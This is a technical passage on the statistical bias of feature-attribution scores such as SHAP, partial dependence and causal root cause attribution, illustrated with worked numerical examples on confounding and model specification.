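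*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) examines whether Kernel SHAP's scores, which come from a random sample of feature subsets, are right on average. It writes each subset as a row z, with a one for each feature in the subset and zeros elsewhere. The Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted regression of the subset's value v(z) on z, constrained to sum to the value of the full feature set minus that of the empty set. The solution depends on a matrix A, which records how often pairs of features occur in the same subset, and a vector b, which records the values of the subsets that contain each feature.

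The original program estimates both A and b from the sampled subsets. Each estimate is right on average, but the solution uses the inverse of A, and the average of an inverse is generally not the inverse of the average. For example, if a number is equally likely to be 1 or 3, its average is 2 and the inverse of that average is 1/2, but the average of its inverses is 2/3. Covert and Lee's alternative calculates A exactly from the known sampling probabilities and estimates only b. The scores are then a linear function of an unbiased estimate, so they are unbiased.

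Covert and Lee could not prove whether the original version was biased. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, answer that it cannot be called unbiased, because there is always some chance that the sampled subsets are too few or too similar to determine a unique solution. In an example with four features, they found the bias negligible for the samples that did have a unique solution. (The formula they print for the bias averages absolute errors, so it actually measures the typical size of an error.)

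On four data sets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy. Covert and Lee recommend the original because nearly all of its error is variance, which falls as the number of samples grows. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* also reports that attempts to remove this kind of bias have generally led to much higher variance.

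All of these results concern a fixed model. Covert and Lee put 95% intervals around the scores for one prediction about a person's income, but the intervals reflect only the uncertainty from choosing subsets at random. With enough computing time, the intervals would shrink toward zero width, even if the training data covered very few people.

A score with no sampling error can still differ from both the score the true regression function would give and the causal effect. In the earlier Gaussian example, the effect of X on Y was +1, but confounding by U made the slope of the conditional mean −0.5. Suppose a model receives only X, and regularisation shrinks its slope to −0.45. Because there is only one feature, the Shapley value of X at x = 2 can be computed without sampling, and it is exactly −0.9. The true regression function would give −1. Setting X to 2 instead of its average of 0 would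 raise Y by 2.

### Scores of the true regression function

In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) estimate a feature's average squared or absolute score, which analysts often use to measure its overall importance. The scores are the marginal Shapley values of the regression function E[Y | X = x], not of a fitted model.

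Simply putting a fitted model in place of the true regression function causes bias. In the Gaussian example, X has a variance of 2, so its true mean squared score is 0.5² × 2 = 0.5. The shrunken model gives 0.45² × 2 = 0.405. Whitehouse and colleagues correct the estimate with the model's prediction errors on new cases. Here the correction is the average of

2 × (the model's score for X) × (Y − the model's output),

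which is 2 × (−0.45) × (−0.05) × 2 = 0.09. The corrected estimate averages 0.495, which reduces the error from 0.095 to 0.005. As in double machine learning, what remains is a product of errors, in this case 0.05² × 2.

The guarantee holds for large samples and requires sufficiently accurate models. It also requires that the combinations of features created by the marginal version can occur in the data, so no two features can always be equal. The mean absolute score needs an extra smoothing step because the absolute value has a kink at zero.

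Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that doctors could use such measures to choose which patient attributes to consider before giving a risky drug. The measures can show which attributes help predict the outcome, but not what changing them would do. A mean squared score of 0.5 does not show the direction of the association, which in this example is opposite to that of the effect.

An explanation can also be unbiased when the model's predictions are biased. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) defines the model bias of a partial dependence plot as the plot's average over fitted models minus the plot of the true function. This equals the model's prediction bias averaged over the rows used in the plot. If the predictions are too high for half the rows and too low by the same amount for the rest, the errors cancel and the plot has no model bias.

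### An error budget

Suppose that the shrunken slope of −0.45 is the average over many training sets. Its bias as an estimate of the causal slope is

−0.45 − 1 = −1.45.

We can divide this into specification error and confounding by inserting the true regression slope:

[−0.45 − (−0.5)] + [−0.5 − 1] = 0.05 − 1.5.

| Source of error | Size | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | −1.5 | Recording U and adjusting for it, or randomising X |
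| Specification | +0.05 | Less shrinkage |
| Random choice of cases | About ±0.03 with 10,000 cases | More cases |
| Random choices by the explanation software | 0 for this gradient | Nothing to reduce |

*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) lists three reasons why an explanation of a fitted model differs from an explanation of the true function: bias in the learning method, variance between training sets, and random sampling by the explanation method. The list omits confounding because the paper's target is the true regression function, and confounding is a source of error only when the target is a causal effect.

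The two biases in the table have opposite signs, so removing the specification error moves the estimate from −0.45 to −0.5, further from the causal slope. A model that ignored X would have a slope of zero, which is closer to the causal slope than either estimate. A better regression model therefore does not necessarily give a better estimate of a causal effect.

Ordinary least squares removes the shrinkage and is exactly unbiased for the regression slope of −0.5. If the noise in Y has a variance of 1, the variance of Y among cases with the same X is 1 + 9 × ½ = 5.5, where the second part comes from U. The standard error with 10,000 cases is

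√[5.5 / (10,000 × 2)] ≈ 0.017,

which gives a 95% interval of about −0.50 ± 0.03. Over repeated samples, such intervals contain the regression slope 95% of the time and almost never contain the causal slope, which is about 90 standard errors away.

### A proof about the causes of a change in revenue

*A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) makes a causal claim of unbiasedness. The paper seeks to explain why a seller's revenue changed between two periods. Revenue on any day is the average price, p, times the number of units sold, n, and p also affects n. The aim is to separate the effect of a change in price from the effect of a change in how much people buy at a given price.

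The contribution of the change in buying is estimated as the average, over days in the new period, of

[n₁ − f̂₀(p₁)] · p₁.

Here n₁ and p₁ are the units sold and the price on a new day, and f̂₀ is a model of how units depended on price in the old period. Suppose a shop sold 100 units a day at $10, then raised the price to $12 and sold 110. If f̂₀ predicts 90 units at $12, the change in buying contributed (110 − 90) × 12 = $240. Revenue rose by $320, so the price change contributed the other $80.

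The proof that this estimator is unbiased has six steps:

1. It defines the true contribution as the average revenue with new prices and new buying behaviour, minus the average revenue with new prices and old buying behaviour.
2. The first of these averages is simply the average revenue in the new period, which the data provide without a model.
3. To find the other average, the proof writes old units as f₀(p) + ε, where f₀ is the true response to price and ε is additive noise.
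4. It assumes that the noise is independent of price, so the average of ε · p₁ equals the average of ε times the average of p₁.
5. It assumes that the noise averages zero, so this product disappears.
6. It assumes that f̂₀ is right on average at every price in the new period. This is where correct specification enters.

The conclusion follows from these assumptions. Step 4 assumes independence, but the noise only needs to average zero at every price, so its spread could vary with price.

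An unrecorded influence on both price and sales breaks step 4. Let D be daily demand and e another source of variation in price, both independent standard normal variables. In the old period, suppose

p := 10 + D + e, n := 100 − 5(p − 10) + 10D.

Raising the price by a dollar reduces sales by 5 units. But prices tend to be higher on days of high demand, and the two effects cancel, so average sales are 100 at every price. A model fitted to these data would predict sales of f̂₀(p) = 100. Suppose the seller then adds $2 to every price and nothing else changes. Average revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,080, entirely because of the price increase. But the estimator attributes −$120 to a change in buying and +$200 to price.

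Step 6 can fail even without confounding. Suppose people buy 100 units at any price up to $11, and 10 fewer for each dollar above that. If the old prices were all between $9 and $11, a constant prediction of 100 fits the old data perfectly, and no test on that data could reveal that the prediction is wrong above $11. At a new price of $13, people buy 80 units, and the estimator attributes (80 − 100) × 13 = −$260 to a change in buying behaviour that never happened.

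Whether an estimator is unbiased also depends on the definition in step 1. In the example where revenue rose by $320, the Shapley value for buying averages its contributions at the old and new prices. If the 20 extra units would also have been sold at $10, this gives (200 + 240)/2 = $220 instead of $240. Zhou and colleagues call the Shapley value misaligned because it averages over orderings of the changes that are impossible when price causes sales. But the causal graph shows only that price influences sales, not that prices must change before people's tastes do. Both numbers are valid measures of different quantities, and an estimator that is unbiased for one is generally biased for the other.

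In their main simulations, Zhou and colleagues use the correct causal graph and take the contribution defined in step 1 as the truth. These simulations show that the estimator works when its assumptions hold, but not that this contribution is the right quantity to estimate. When they tested two older methods with an incorrect graph, both methods failed to find the right causes. In one case, a software check also failed to reject the incorrect graph.

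Zhou and colleagues also offer a faster estimator, which multiplies the average change in units by the overall price (total revenue divided by total units). They claim it is unbiased if buying changes by the same amount at every price. However, their proof treats price as independent of units sold, even though price influences units sold in the theorem. Suppose a seller sells 120 units at $8 on half the days and 80 units at $12 on the rest, 20 more than before at each price. The original estimator gives (20 × 8 + 20 × 12)/2 = $200. The overall price is only $9.60 because more units sell on cheap days, so the faster estimator gives $192. The difference is small when prices vary little, which may be why the two estimators gave nearly identical results in the simulations.

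### Three common misreadings

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three statements that researchers have wrongly based on attribution scores:

- A feature caused the model's prediction.
- Raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score.
- One feature matters more than another for the real phenomenon.

Only the third needs strong assumptions about how the data arose, although Sarpong and Commey say that all three do. The first two concern the model's output, so anyone can test them by changing the input and running the model again. For the same reason, Sarpong and Commey are right to describe gradients as associational for effects on the outcome, but not for effects on the model's output.

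The first statement can be wrong because a positive score does not mean that the output depends on that feature alone. Suppose a model returns 1 if either of two independent features is 1, and each feature is 1 half the time. When both are 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.125, but changing either one alone leaves the output at 1. Saying that one of them "caused" the prediction is therefore ambiguous unless we specify what would have happened to the other.

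The second statement is wrong because a score is not a slope. The shrunken model gives X a score of −0.9 at x = 2, but raising X by one unit lowers the output by only 0.45.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that even the sign of a score can fail to show whether a small change in a feature would raise or lower the output. The result covers methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. Suppose a model with one feature returns 0 at x = 0, 5 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 2. With a baseline of zero, the score at x = 2 is +3, although raising x further would lower the output if the decline continues. A model whose output rises steadily from 0 to 3 over the same range would have the same score.

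Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for sufficiently flexible models, no rule based only on such scores can be guaranteed to beat random guessing on questions like this. The guarantee would have to hold for every model in the class, so we can't infer from the theorem how often scores mislead in practice. They recommend asking a precise question about the model and answering it by running the model on suitable inputs. For very small changes, a gradient is enough.

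The third statement is about the outcome, and a score can fail to support it even when no feature is related to the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which X₁ and X₂ are always equal and Y is independent of both. All three variables have mean zero and variance one. The model f = x₁ − x₂ always returns zero, which is the best possible prediction, and its mean squared error is 1. Shuffling X₁ breaks the equality and raises the error to 3, so X₁ has a permutation importance of 2 even though it contains no information about Y.

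### When describing the model is enough

Many uses of attribution scores do not require a causal effect on the outcome. An engineer debugging the model in the Gaussian example needs to know that its slope is −0.45. A score of +1 would correctly describe the causal effect on the outcome but hide the fault in the model. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model responds to an applicant's postcode does not need to know whether moving house would make the applicant more likely to repay.

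Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) strongly criticize explanation methods in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* and argue that the field needs a new direction, but they also say that its tools are useful for debugging. They note that "explanation" in this field generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works. For debugging a model or describing how it works, a score only needs to measure the right property of the model with little sampling error.

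Scores can also help researchers find associations worth investigating. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who has measured several biological markers and wants to know which are associated with a disease. The doctor might also ask which markers still help to predict the disease once all the others are known. These questions can have different answers, and no single importance score is enough for both. If a feature is independent of the other features among cases with the same outcome, a non-zero permutation importance implies that the feature is associated with the outcome. A value of zero is weaker evidence, because the model may have failed to learn an association that exists.

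An association can be a good reason to run an experiment even if its cause is unknown. In the Gaussian example, a researcher could correctly take the negative slope as a sign that X and Y are related. If the researcher then randomised X, they would find that its effect on Y is positive. The score would have helped them choose the experiment but not predict its result.

### What a sound claim has to state

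Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attribution scores. It covers the model, the baseline, the value function, the sampling and its uncertainty, among other things. But none of the ten items specifically asks for a causal graph or an adjustment set, so a study could follow the checklist and still leave readers unable to judge a claim about an effect. A claim that a score is unbiased needs to state five things:

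- **The estimand:** the exact slope, difference or Shapley value, including the population and the value function where these matter.
- **Output or outcome:** whether the score describes a model's response to its inputs or a change in the real quantity it predicts.
- **The adjustment set:** for an effect on the outcome, the covariates that the analyst adjusted for and the reasons for thinking that they remove confounding.
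- **The model assumption:** whether the result requires the fitted model to be correct, to converge to the true function, or only to be the model under study.
- **The source of randomness:** whether the expectation and any interval cover the choice of subsets, the choice of cases, the training of the model, or several of these.

In the Gaussian example, the shrunken model's output falls by exactly 0.45 for each unit increase in X, which requires no assumption about the world. The least-squares fit to 10,000 cases shows that the average of Y falls by 0.50 ± 0.03 per unit increase in observed X, assuming that the regression is linear and the cases are a random sample. Calling that slope the effect of X also requires assuming that X and Y have no common cause, which is false in this example.
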